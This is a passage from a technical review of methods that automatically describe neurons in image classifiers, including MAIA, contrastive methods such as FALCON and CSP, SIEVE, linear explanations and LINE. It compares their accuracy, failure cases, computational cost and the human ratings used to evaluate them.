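Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three networks, and human experts described a quarter of these neurons using the same tools as MAIA. From each description, GPT-4 wrote prompts for pictures that should or should not activate the neuron. MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than MILAN's for all three networks, and often about as well as the experts'. The results were similar on 85 artificial neurons with known behaviour, some of which respond to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. The researchers did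 not compare MAIA with Describe-and-Dissect.

MAIA still needed human guidance because it tended to look for confirming evidence and to draw conclusions from a few images. It can also fail to produce a description. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran it with the newer GPT-4o on 100 ResNet-50 neurons, about ten had no description after the first attempt. The open models tried in place of GPT-4o did worse because they could not write working code and lost track of the images in long prompts.

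Later in 2025, Josep Lopez Camuñas and colleagues presented OpenMAIA, a version of MAIA based on open-source models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) extends MAIA with an agent that can reuse the results of one experiment in the next, and keeps the tool that describes highlighted regions. Zaigrajew and colleagues object that MAIA and OpenMAIA are themselves complex and hard to interpret. LINE's scoreboard is easier to check, as the weightlifting record shows, but LINE follows a fixed loop, so it could not have tested removing the animals from the grass.

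Being able to experiment doesn't guarantee a correct name either. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used MAIA to name a few dozen features of an image classifier. MAIA called one of them "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the pictures that activate this feature probably show the handle of a chainsaw. The feature responds consistently to handles on machinery, so the name is too specific but not completely wrong. The paper recommends that a person check every name, which is feasible for a few dozen features but not for thousands.

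## Features that occur together and neurons that respond to several things

Cropping an image to the active region removes objects beside that region but not objects that overlap it. A spider usually sits in the middle of its web, so a crop that shows the web well also shows the spider. Masks have the same problem, because activation maps from late layers are too coarse to separate a spider from the threads around it.

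*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a sparse autoencoder feature whose top images almost all show spiders. Methods that use only those images produced labels such as "spider" and "garden spider". "Spider web" is the better label, because generated pictures of spiders activated the feature only weakly and its fifth-strongest image shows a web with no spider. A convolutional neuron could behave in the same way.

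### Contrastive examples

A contrastive example is an image that resembles a neuron's top images but activates the neuron only weakly. The cat on a sofa is a contrastive example for the carton neuron, and a spider on a leaf would be one for the web feature.

FALCON was the first of these methods to use such images. Kalibhat and colleagues look for images in which the feature under study is below its average but the network's other features closely match those of the top images. FALCON also extracts words from these images and deletes them from the feature's description. This removed "white" and "dog" from the komondor feature's description and left "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". For another feature, the contrastive images showed ordinary vans. Deleting their words left "ambulance" and "side", which fits a feature that responds to emergency vehicles seen from the side.

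Bouanani and colleagues object that FALCON either keeps or deletes a word, although a word can be partly right. FALCON also compares cropped top images with whole contrastive images. If the right object appears in a contrastive image but is too small to raise the average activation much, FALCON may delete the correct word.

### Subtracting the contrast

Contrastive Semantic Projection, or CSP, replaces the deletion with a subtraction between CLIP vectors. For each of a neuron's 30 top images x⁺, it finds the most similar image x⁻ among those that activate the neuron less than average. CLIP turns the two images into vectors φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻), both of length one, and the method computes

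v = φ(x⁺) − γ·⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩·φ(x⁻)

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which measures how far the first vector extends in the direction of the second. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the subtraction. The method adds up the 30 results, giving more weight to images with higher activation, and chooses the word whose CLIP vector has the largest inner product with the total.

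Suppose the directions for "web" and "spider" are perpendicular unit vectors, c and f. A top image showing both has the vector 0.8c + 0.6f, and the contrastive image, which shows only a spider, has the vector f. The inner product of these two image vectors is 0.6, so at full strength (γ = 1) the method subtracts 0.6f and leaves only the web component, 0.8c. At half strength, it subtracts 0.3f and leaves 0.8c + 0.3f.

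The same calculation corrects the label "cat" that CLIP-Dissect and WWW gave the carton neuron. It multiplies a word's similarity to the contrastive image by the similarity between the two images, then subtracts the product from the word's similarity to the top image. The top image, the kitten in the carton, had similarities of 0.29 to "cat" and 0.25 to "carton". The contrastive image, the cat on the sofa, had similarities of 0.30 and 0.17. If the similarity between the two images is 0.8, the full-strength scores are 0.29 − 0.24 = 0.05 for "cat" and 0.25 − 0.136 = 0.114 for "carton".

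Bouanani and colleagues tested the method on 200 neurons from the last stage of each of two ResNets, with the class names of a larger version of ImageNet as the word list. They generated pictures from each label and expressed the neuron's average activation on them as a percentage of its highest activation in the probing dataset. SemanticLens, the method that CSP extends, also averages the CLIP vectors of the top images but subtracts nothing:

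| Method | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 28.2 | 35.3 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1 | 36.2 |
| CSP, half strength | 31.2 | 37.4 |
| CSP, full strength | 34.4 | 37.1 |

The standard errors are about 2 points, so the differences on ResNet-101 could easily be due to chance. But CSP clearly outperforms CLIP-Dissect when Bouanani and colleagues pool these neurons with 400 sparse-autoencoder features and compare the methods neuron by neuron. On real photographs, however, the gain for ResNet-50 is tiny. The correlation between a neuron's activation and the fit of its label was 0.216 for CSP and 0.208 for CLIP-Dissect.

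Expanding the word list helped more than the subtraction did. Bouanani and colleagues showed nine of a neuron's top images to a vision–language model, which answers questions about images, and asked what they share. Adding its answers to the word list raised CSP's score on ResNet-50 from 34.4 to 39.1. When they also showed it nine contrastive images and asked what was present only in the first set, the score was 41.2. These longer lists also raised CLIP-Dissect's score, to 36.4 and 38.9 respectively.

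One neuron in ResNet-101 responds to natural scenery with many trees. When the model proposed labels from the top images alone, CSP chose "cedar of Lebanon", whose pictures reached only 7% of the neuron's highest activation. When the model was also given the contrastive images, which showed grass, mountains and snow, it proposed "natural forest setting". CSP chose that label, and its pictures reached 25%.

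Contrast can also work without CLIP and with properties that captions rarely mention. Concept induction searches for a logical expression that covers the images that strongly activate a neuron and excludes those that activate it weakly. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) build these expressions from measurements of edges, texture and similar properties in patches of farm images. They tested 48,013 links between a neuron and a property on new images, and 27.4% held up. The share was 40.2% in middle layers and 12.0% in deep ones, probably because edges and textures describe deep neurons less well.

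### When the subtraction removes too much

CSP can remove part of the true concept if the contrastive image also contains it. Suppose the top image is still 0.8c + 0.6f but the contrastive image is 0.6c + 0.8f, perhaps because it shows a few loose threads. The two images now have a similarity of 0.96, and full-strength subtraction leaves 0.224c − 0.168f. The web's coefficient is still larger than the spider's, but it has fallen from 0.8 to 0.224. Subtraction doesn't shrink a chance detail that appears only in the top image, so a detail with a coefficient of 0.25 would now outweigh the web. Half-strength subtraction leaves 0.512c + 0.216f, so the web still outweighs both the spider and the detail.

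Skin images come close to this case. Bouanani and colleagues applied CSP to 64 sparse-autoencoder features of a CLIP model for skin lesions, and the top and contrastive images had an average similarity of exactly 0.96. These are the correlations between activation and label, first with only the names of eight diagnoses to choose from and then with added labels that GPT-5.2 proposed from both sets of images:

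| Method | Diagnoses only | With added labels |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.215 | 0.229 |
| SemanticLens | 0.183 | 0.200 |
| CSP, half strength | 0.167 | 0.253 |
| CSP, full strength | 0.122 | 0.216 |

With only the diagnoses, subtraction made the labels worse, and stronger subtraction made them worse still. With the longer list, half strength did best, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was only about one standard error. The best argument for contrast here is a single feature that several other methods labelled "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the picture was taken. CSP, using contrastive images that were also close-ups of this kind, labelled it "longitudinal nail streaks".

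A stranger failure occurred with a feature that responds to elephants. Its contrastive images showed other animals from the same habitat, so subtraction at full strength removed most of what CLIP associates with animals. The best remaining match was "elephant tree", a plant. At half strength, the label was "African elephant". Bouanani and colleagues have no principled way to choose the strength γ in advance. Full strength worked best for the ResNet-50 neurons and half strength for the skin lesions.

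Subtraction can also split a single concept. If a neuron responds only to cats in cartons, a picture of a cat on a sofa is a valid contrastive example, and subtracting it leaves "carton". A picture of an empty carton would show that this description is wrong, because the neuron wouldn't respond to it either. But CSP uses the image with the highest CLIP similarity, and for a picture dominated by a cat, that will usually be another cat.

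### Neurons with more than one meaning

Contrast relies on a neuron's top images having something in common. Kalibhat and colleagues found features whose top images had nothing in common that they could see. In a ResNet-50 trained on unlabeled images, one feature responds strongly to both fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals. A second responds to rockets and to morels, which are mushrooms with pitted caps. The images that strongly activate both features show only the texture of morels. When the first feature is active together with a third, the images show coral reefs.

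FALCON can therefore describe a group of features. It takes the images that strongly activate all of them and crops each image to the area where their heat maps overlap. The resulting descriptions are clear, but each one describes a group of features, so a person who wants to know what one neuron does still has to read several descriptions.

Kalibhat and colleagues report that roughly 20% of features meet their criterion for individual description, and Bouanani and colleagues repeat this figure as a limitation of FALCON. The share reached 25.63% in one network trained without labels but was below 1% in the ordinary ResNet-50. The criterion concerns only the strength of the activations, so the other 80% are not necessarily polysemantic. The feature for mushrooms and corals meets the criterion, while a neuron with a single clear meaning fails if its activations are only moderately high.

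### SIEVE: one label per group of crops

SIEVE, the method of Ji and colleagues, looks for several meanings within one neuron. It keeps only neurons whose 99th percentile of activation is more than ten times the median. For each remaining neuron, it crops the 20 top images around the region of highest activation. An image encoder turns the crops into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones, with the number of groups set to make them compact and well separated. The method then uses CLIP to choose the two best words for each group from a fixed list.

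Here is why grouping can matter, with invented similarities for a neuron whose crops are half mushrooms and half corals:

| Word | Mushroom crops | Coral crops | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mushroom" | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| "coral" | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| "spotted" | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

"Spotted" is the best match on average across all the crops, but the best matches within the groups are "mushroom" and "coral". Grouping improves the description if the neuron detects two separate things. If it detects spots, "spotted" was correct, and grouping replaced it with the names of two spotted objects. Pictures of mushrooms and corals would activate the neuron in both cases, so telling the cases apart would require testing another kind of spotted object, such as a ladybird.

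In its last stage, SIEVE tests each label on generated pictures. It measures the label's activation rate, which is the share of pictures that raise the neuron's activation into its top 1%, and discards labels with below-average rates. This can separate features that overlap in the original images. For example, one neuron in a ResNet-18 received the labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", which both fit pictures of the same kind of dog. The activation rate was 26% for the beards and 98% for the coat.

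### How much of SIEVE's lead comes from selection

SIEVE's mean activation rate on a ResNet-50 was 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect and 51.46% for Describe-and-Dissect. However, SIEVE's figure covers only the labels that passed its own test.

For example, four labels with rates of 90%, 80%, 40% and 10% have a mean of 55%. Discarding the two below the mean raises it to 85% without improving any label. CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect would also score higher if they could drop their worst labels.

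Luck adds to the effect. Some labels pass because the generator happened to draw suitable pictures, and if the final mean uses those same pictures, the same luck biases the mean. Computing the mean from a second set of pictures would remove this bias.

Ji and colleagues measured what happens without some of the stages:

| Screen neurons | Group crops | Discard weak labels | Mean activation rate |
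|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 45.57% |
| yes | yes | no | 72.87% |
| no | yes | yes | 77.90% |
| yes | no | yes | 81.52% |
| yes | yes | yes | 86.29% |

With none of the three stages, the method does worse than both CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect. Only grouping produces different labels, since the other two stages decide which neurons and labels count. Grouping adds less than 5 points when the other two are in place. Screening and grouping together raise the rate by 27 points before any label is discarded, but this gain could come from better labels or from leaving out difficult neurons. Testing grouping alone would settle the question.

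The correct labels for the output neurons are known, so the methods can be checked on them without relying on generated pictures. With a list of 3,000 common words, the average similarity between label and class name was 0.791 for SIEVE and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect. With the concepts from Broden, CLIP-Dissect was slightly ahead, at 0.794 against 0.785. Each output neuron represents a single class, so grouping has little chance to help. Still, a method whose labels were generally 50% better should have a clearer lead here.

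Discarding doubtful labels is useful because a reader is better off with no description than with a wrong one. But the rate should be reported with the share of neurons that keep a label, because a method that described only the three easiest neurons could score close to 100%.

### Several labels in Describe-and-Dissect

Bai and colleagues adapt Describe-and-Dissect to polysemantic neurons with a smaller change. They keep several of the best of the five candidate labels instead of only the top one. They treat kept labels with a CLIP similarity above 0.81 as near-duplicates and retain only the top ones.

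One neuron in layer 2 of a ResNet-50 receives labels for polka dots and mostly black-and-white metal textures. The labels for a neuron in layer 3 include interior elements and, again, black and white. These added details are informative, but most describe further aspects of the same pictures. One photograph can show an interior and be black and white, whereas mushrooms and corals appear in different photographs.

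The procedure makes separate meanings hard to find because every candidate comes from the same list of captions, and the language model has to name what most of them share. If half the captions mention mushrooms and half mention corals, neither theme covers most of the list, so the model is likely to give a vague label that fits both. Bai and colleagues report this kind of failure for a layer 3 neuron that was labelled "patterned items" and is either polysemantic or has no clear meaning. Grouping the images before captioning them, as SIEVE does with its crops, would let the language model summarise each theme separately.

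### Meanings at lower activations

Grouping a neuron's top images can't reveal a meaning that appears only further down the ranking. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in layer 4 of a ResNet-50, neuron 136, that responds most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dogs and similar animals. If all 20 of its top images show snow, SIEVE will miss the response to dogs.

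A neuron's weaker responses also affect the network's output. Oikarinen and Weng switched off each neuron of the ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much the accuracy and the loss changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images with the highest activation, the only ones CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for 1.5% of a neuron's total effect. The 15 that MILAN uses accounted for 0.26%, and the top tenth of all images for 31%. A top-100 image still has more than seven times the effect of an average image, so it is reasonable to start with these images, but a description based on them alone leaves out most of what the neuron does.

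Their alternative is to describe the neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

s(x) = w₁·P(c₁|x) + w₂·P(c₂|x) + …

Here P(c|x) is the probability that image x contains concept c, and s(x) is the predicted activation. The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. SigLIP scores each concept separately, so a high probability for "snow" does not lower the probability for "dog", whereas it would in CLIP-Dissect's softmax.

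The method first fits weights for thousands of concepts at once, pushing most of the weights to zero. It then builds a short list one concept at a time. At each step, it tries the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and adds the one that most improves the correlation between predicted and actual activation on held-out images. It stops when the best addition would raise the correlation by less than 0.02, or after ten concepts. Neurons in layer 4 get 4.68 concepts on average.

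If the weights were 5 for "snow" and 2 for "dog", the formula would predict an activation of 5 for a ski slope, 2 for a dog on a sofa and 7 for a husky in the snow. The first two predictions suit a neuron that responds to two separate things. A sum is less suitable for a neuron that responds only when two things appear together. If a neuron responds to dogs only when they are on a leash, any positive weight on "dog" wrongly predicts some response to a dog without one.

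The fit covers all the images, including those that hardly activate the neuron, so it also uses the evidence that contrastive methods rely on. An image of a cat on a sofa that doesn't activate the neuron lowers the weight of "cat". However, the fit does not use the location of the activation. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that this makes their method less suitable for early layers, where cropping matters most.

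On new images, the correlation between the method's predicted activations and the actual activations in layer 4 was 0.377, about twice CLIP-Dissect's 0.187. Some of this lead comes from the method's design, because it optimises for the whole range of activations and may use several concepts where CLIP-Dissect uses one. The method and the test also used similar SigLIP models, but this explains only part of the difference, since the correlations were still 0.296 and 0.173 when an older CLIP model supplied the test probabilities.

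A harder test replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how closely the network's output matches the original. Always inserting the neuron's average activation scores 0, and a perfect prediction scores 1. The linear explanations scored 0.073 and CLIP-Dissect 0.022. So even four or five weighted concepts miss nearly all of the neuron's effect on the output, and Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no short description.

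Ji and colleagues argue against using weak activations because they can make an explanation ambiguous. Bouanani and colleagues' comparison suggests that there is a case both for using them and for leaving them out. For the ResNet-50 neurons, linear explanations had the best correlation on real photographs, at 0.247 compared with 0.216 for CSP. But the pictures generated from their labels reached only 31.0% of the neuron's highest activation, against 34.4% for CSP. A description of what activates a neuron most strongly is therefore not necessarily the best guide to its behaviour on ordinary images.

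### Neurons that respond when something is absent

Some neurons also encode the absence of a concept. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron does this if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation.

Negative weights alone can produce this. Suppose a neuron takes the previous layer's signal for a red coat and subtracts its signal for a spaniel's snout. An Irish setter with a coat signal of 3 and a snout signal of 0 gives an activation of 3, while a spaniel with the same coat signal and a snout signal of 2 gives 1. The neuron's top images will all show red coats without spaniel snouts, so a description drawn from them will mention the coat. Crops of these images can't show that a snout lowers the activation, because none of the images contains one.

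Hesse and colleagues look for the image patches that activate the neuron least. They measure activation before the network replaces negative totals with zero, because afterwards a patch that suppresses the neuron looks the same as one that fails to activate it.

To test whether such patches really suppress a neuron, they took its 100 top images and pasted a patch of 48 × 48 pixels into a random corner of each. The average activations over the neurons in the last layer were:

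| Patch added | ResNet-50 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 2.98 |
| Random | 0.16 | 2.68 |
| Least activating | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Most activating | 0.25 | 3.88 |

Covering a corner of the image makes little difference by itself, but covering it with one of the neuron's least activating patches removes most of the response, even though whatever activated the neuron is usually still in the picture. Hesse and colleagues also tried patches of the concepts that compositional explanations exclude with AND NOT, and these lowered the activation no more than random patches did. AND NOT means that a neuron's active regions don't overlap with a concept, which can be true even if the concept has no effect on the neuron.

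The suppressing patches often come from a closely related class. One neuron that matters for recognising border collies is suppressed by parts of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Hesse and colleagues show only three such neurons, so it's unclear how often a suppressing concept has a simple name.

Linear explanations could include a suppressing concept with a negative weight, but the search tries the concepts with the highest weights first, and the method uses activations with the negative values removed. Contrastive examples come closer to showing what suppresses a neuron. A spaniel is a likely contrastive image for the setter neuron, because it looks similar and activates the neuron less. But FALCON and CSP use contrastive images only to remove words from the description. To find out whether the spaniel suppresses the neuron, someone would have to add a spaniel's snout to a picture of a setter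 and see whether the activation falls.

Correcting only for a feature's presence can leave a bias in place, because a network may also use the feature's absence as evidence. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on skin images in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. They then applied a standard correction that discourages the network from using the patch as evidence of a benign lesion. When they put patches beside malignant lesions, the network correctly classified only 17% of those lesions, because it still used the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Correcting for both the presence and the absence of the patch raised this to 43%.

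## Computational cost

Describe-and-Dissect takes an average of 38.8 seconds per neuron on one Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. Bai and colleagues call this figure relatively high and say they haven't yet optimised the method for speed. The four stages of a ResNet-50 end in 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, or 3,840 neurons in all. Describing all of them would take about 41 hours, including 22 for the last stage.

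The method describes each neuron independently, so several GPUs can share the work:

| Neurons | 1 GPU | 8 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,840 (ends of the four stages) | 41 hours | 5.2 hours | 39 minutes |
| 26,560 (every convolutional layer of a ResNet-50) | 286 hours | 36 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 100,000 | 1,078 hours | 135 hours | 17 hours |

More GPUs shorten the wait but not the total GPU time, so the bill stays about the same. These figures assume that nothing else slows the work. GPT-3.5 Turbo runs on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI's rate limits could become the bottleneck when 64 GPUs send requests at once.

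### Fixed costs and costs per neuron

A rough formula for the running time is

T = (F + n·c) / G

where F is the work done once, c is the work for each neuron, n is the number of neurons and G is the number of GPUs.

The largest fixed computation is passing the probing dataset through the network. One pass produces the activation maps of every neuron in every layer, so it takes as long for one neuron as for 3,840. CLIP-Dissect also computes a matrix of image–word similarities once and reuses it. After that, each neuron needs only some arithmetic on stored numbers. Oikarinen and Weng described the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 in 3 minutes 50 seconds on a Tesla P100, an older GPU than the V100. Those layers have 3,904 neurons, including 64 in the first convolutional layer, so the average is 0.06 seconds per neuron.

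With Describe-and-Dissect, nearly all the time goes into n·c. Recording the activations should take minutes, judging by CLIP-Dissect's total, while the rest of the work starts afresh for every neuron. With ten top images per neuron, the operations add up as follows:

| Operation | Per neuron | For 3,840 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP captions | 10 | 38,400 |
| Captions shortened by GPT-3.5 | 10 | 38,400 |
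| Candidate descriptions from GPT-3.5 | 5 | 19,200 |
| Images generated by Stable Diffusion | 50 | 192,000 |
| Generated images passed through the network | 50 | 192,000 |

Bai and colleagues don't say how the 38.8 seconds divide among these steps. Even if image generation took all of it, each image would take less than 0.8 seconds. That seems fast for a V100, so it makes sense to time the method on a few neurons before a large run.

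LINE can need about twice as many images. It generates five for each concept, which makes 50 in the ten rounds, 5 for the summary and up to 50 for the ten names on the starting list. Zaigrajew and colleagues timed each stage for 50 neurons near the output of a ResNet-50, using an H100, a much newer GPU:

| Stage | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generating images | 6.34 | 88.0% |
| Proposing concepts with Llama | 0.59 | 8.2% |
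| Loading the two generative models | 0.25 | 3.4% |
| Running the examined network | 0.03 | 0.4% |

The total of 7.2 hours comes to 518 seconds per neuron. If LINE generated 105 new images for every neuron, each took about 4.3 seconds. LINE needs about 13 times as long as Describe-and-Dissect on a faster GPU, although it generates only twice as many images. The image generator probably explains much of the difference, since Stable Diffusion XL is considerably larger than the early versions of Stable Diffusion.

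### Published running times

The next table lists the published times. The first four rows come from Oikarinen and Weng's comparison on the same five layers, with the time per neuron calculated from the total.

| Method | Hardware | Neurons | Total | Per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | P100 | 3,904 | 3 min 50 s | 0.06 s |
| MILAN | P100 | 3,904 | 55 min 30 s | 0.85 s |
| Network Dissection | P100 | 3,904 | over 4 h | over 3.7 s |
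| Compositional explanations | P100 | 3,904 | well over 14 h | well over 13 s |
| Describe-and-Dissect | V100 | not stated | not stated | 38.8 s |
| LINE, ResNet-50 (Places365) | A100 and H100 | 600 | 68 h | 411 s |
| LINE, ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | A100 and H100 | 564 | 82 h | 521 s |

The GPUs get newer towards the bottom, so the gaps would be wider on equal hardware. By these figures, Describe-and-Dissect takes roughly 650 times as long per neuron as CLIP-Dissect. Describe-and-Dissect takes 41 hours for 3,840 neurons. At 411 seconds per neuron, LINE would need 438 hours for the same number, about 18 days on one GPU.

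LINE's times are hard to reconcile. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the lower averages to using H100s for some layers. But the run on H100s alone took 518 seconds per neuron, longer than the average of 411 seconds for the same type of network on mixed hardware. Perhaps some runs could reuse images from earlier ones. Until someone explains the discrepancy, 400 to 550 seconds is a safer estimate than any single figure.

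Ji and colleagues give no running time for SIEVE, but the number of images it generates gives some idea of how much computation it needs. SIEVE tests two words for each group of crops, so it tests six words for a neuron with three groups. If it generated ten images per word, as Describe-and-Dissect does per candidate, that neuron would require 60 images. SAND should need much less computation, because it encodes masked images for each neuron but generates images only for evaluation.

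MAIA has no fixed number of operations, since the agent decides how many experiments to run. Stammer and colleagues consider it too computationally intensive for thousands of features but practical for a few dozen.

### What cropping adds

Bai and colleagues time only the complete method, so the cost of cropping is a matter of estimation. It is probably small.

Cropping salient regions requires the full activation map, while ranking whole images requires only its mean. For one image, the maps at the ends of ResNet-50's four stages contain about 1.5 million values, compared with 3,840 means. At four bytes per value, saving all the maps for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take about 300 gigabytes, whereas the means fit into less than one gigabyte. It makes more sense to save only the means and recompute the maps for the top images. At worst, this requires running the whole probing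 dataset through the network a second time.

Each crop then needs its own pass through the network, so ten images with four crops each would add 40 passes per neuron. In LINE's timings, the examined network took about two seconds per neuron for up to 105 images, so 40 crops should take about a second on an H100 and somewhat longer on a V100. Finding the threshold and drawing the boxes is simple arithmetic on a small grid.

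The later steps of Describe-and-Dissect take the same amount of computation with or without crops, because the method selects a fixed number of images from the crops and whole images combined. BLIP writes no more captions and GPT-3.5 receives no more requests, so leaving out the crops would save very little time.

CLIP-Dissect needs little compute, so adding crops would increase the total noticeably. With twenty crops for each of 3,840 neurons, CLIP would have to encode 76,800 images, more than the ImageNet validation set contains, and every other network would need its own set of crops.

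### Savings that leave the descriptions unchanged

LINE can save a lot of computation by storing its generated images, because it always uses the same random seed for the same concept and would otherwise generate identical images again. The names on its starting lists all come from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so 5,000 stored images are enough for the starting lists of any number of neurons. Without storage, 3,840 neurons would need up to 192,000. If the published time of 518 seconds includes generating new images for every starting list, storage would cut it to about 307 seconds, a saving of 41%. Storage would save a little more time whenever Llama proposes a concept that already has a score, which happened in three of the ten rounds for the weightlifting neuron.

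Storing pictures for reuse helps Describe-and-Dissect less, because GPT-3.5 writes the candidates freely and most phrases will appear only once or a few times. Some recur, such as "blue-themed scenes", and reusing their pictures would be reasonable, but a badly drawn set would then affect every neuron with that candidate. LINE already has this weakness because of its fixed seeds.

Sending GPT-3.5 the requests for several neurons at once would also save time, since the GPU could generate images for one neuron while GPT-3.5 processes the request for another. The descriptions would not change, apart from the usual randomness of the language model.

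### Savings that change the descriptions

Bai and colleagues suggest skipping the final selection when computing time is limited. This avoids generating all 50 images, which is probably most of the computation, and lowered the average human rating by only 0.13 points out of 5. One compromise is to generate images only when the five candidates differ in meaning. The similarity limit that removes near-duplicates when a neuron gets several labels could be used to check this. This might save the most computation in layer 1, where selection brought no improvement.

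LINE can use even less computation by skipping the search and returning the best name on the starting list. In Zaigrajew and colleagues' comparison, this lowers LINE's average AUC over the four convolutional networks from 0.95 to 0.90 and its correlation on real photographs (multiplied by ten) from 0.56 to 0.52.

With stored images, one could even score all 1,000 class names for every neuron in a single pass. Generating the 5,000 images would take about six hours on an H100, roughly 1% of the 553 hours that full LINE would need for 3,840 neurons at 518 seconds each. Other networks could use the same images. The drawback is that the vocabulary would be limited to ImageNet classes, which include no good name for a filter that detects blue.

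Reducing the number of rounds saves less. When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE for 20 rounds, the best score rose quickly until about round 5, more slowly until round 15 and very little after that. Stopping after five rounds instead of ten would require 25 fewer images per neuron. This is 24% of the original 105, or 45% of the 55 that remain once the starting images are stored.

The best concepts activated the neurons less when the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5 replaced the XL version (p = 0.04 over 100 neurons). This doesn't prove that the descriptions were worse, because the smaller model may have drawn the same concepts less well. The larger FLUX.1 did not significantly improve on XL, so there is little reason to use the extra computation here.

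For the language model, cost mostly means price. GPT-4 Turbo cost 20 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo when Bai and colleagues compared them, while LLaMA 2 was free. On 26 output neurons, the average similarity between description and class name was 0.64 with GPT-3.5, 0.76 with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.74 with LLaMA 2. This comparison probably overstates the case for the free model, because GPT-3.5 scored 0.76 on all 1,000 output neurons, which makes its 0.64 on these 26 suspiciously low.

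Bai and colleagues also replaced BLIP and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, which can process the images directly. This could reduce the 25 captions and requests per neuron to a handful. They found the descriptions similar in many cases but preferred the original combination where BLIP captioned the images better. Newer captioning models are not always better, since BLIP-2 missed some low-level concepts in early layers that BLIP had described.

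### Describing fewer neurons

The remaining option is to describe only some of the neurons, which does not affect the individual descriptions but leaves gaps in the account of the network.

SIEVE's screening adds almost no computation because it needs only the activations from the first pass. Ji and colleagues tried thresholds from 4 to 12 before settling on 10. The mean activation rate of the remaining labels stayed between 85.6% and 86.3%, so a stricter threshold doesn't seem to make those labels worse. They don't report how many neurons pass at each threshold, which is needed to calculate how much computation the screening saves.

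Stammer and colleagues select features by their usefulness for a task. Their method starts with 8,192 sparse-autoencoder features and builds a small classifier that imitates a more complex one. In each round, it searches for images on which the two classifiers differ most and adds the feature that best accounts for the difference. An easy task with ten classes needed 34 features on average, while a task with seven types of skin lesion needed 447.

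At 38.8 seconds each, 34 descriptions would take 22 minutes and 447 would take just under five hours, compared with 88 hours for all 8,192. Such a short list also makes MAIA's experiments practical. But the selection applies to one task and one classifier, and a feature that doesn't help recognise skin lesions may be essential for another task. Someone who wants to know everything a network has learned still has to describe the rest.

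## How descriptions are tested

For most neurons nobody knows the correct description, so researchers judge a proposed one indirectly. They can ask people whether it fits the images that activate the neuron most, or generate pictures from it and measure how strongly the neuron responds. The choice of test can change which method looks best. Describe-and-Dissect clearly beats CLIP-Dissect when people compare the descriptions with the most activating images, but not when they compare them with images from the neuron's whole range of activation.

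### Output neurons with known names

Output neurons are the exception, because the name of the class that each one learned to recognise is the right answer. Bai and colleagues described all 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-50 with Describe-and-Dissect and MILAN, the two methods that write their own phrases. They then measured how close each description came to the class name, using CLIP's text encoder, BERTScore and mpnet, a model that turns sentences into vectors:

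| Similarity to the class name | Describe-and-Dissect | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| mpnet | 0.459 | 0.279 |
| CLIP | 0.760 | 0.708 |
| BERTScore | 0.829 | 0.821 |

Describe-and-Dissect scores highest on all three measures, but its score is 65% higher than MILAN's on mpnet and only 1% higher on BERTScore. CLIP and BERTScore give high values even to loosely related phrases, which makes the differences between methods look smaller. Bai and colleagues left out CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection because those methods' concept lists can include the class names themselves.

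Success on this test may not carry over to hidden layers, where a neuron may respond to several things or to a pattern that has no common name. For instance, replacing the captions with single words caused problems only in hidden layers. An output neuron also has no activation map and therefore no active region to crop, so the test cannot measure how well a method describes local concepts.

Researchers can also test descriptions without class names. For 500 random pairs of output neurons, Bai and colleagues compared the similarity of the two neurons' top ten images with the similarity of their descriptions. The correlation was 0.44, so neurons with similar images tended to get similar descriptions. Researchers could run the same test on hidden layers, but a method that wrongly described every blue filter as "underwater" would still score well because its mistakes would be consistent.

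### Ratings of the top ten images

For hidden neurons, Bai and colleagues relied mainly on paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They chose 200 neurons at random from each of four layers of a ResNet-50, and three workers judged each neuron. A worker saw the ten top-activating images and four descriptions, one from each method. For one neuron the choices were "blinds", "grid", "Red and white colored objects" and "monochrome patterns". The worker rated from 1 to 5 whether each description fitted most of the images, then picked the best of the four. A smaller study covered 50 neurons per layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes:

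| Method | ResNet-50, rating | ResNet-50, picked as best | ResNet-18, rating | ResNet-18, picked as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |

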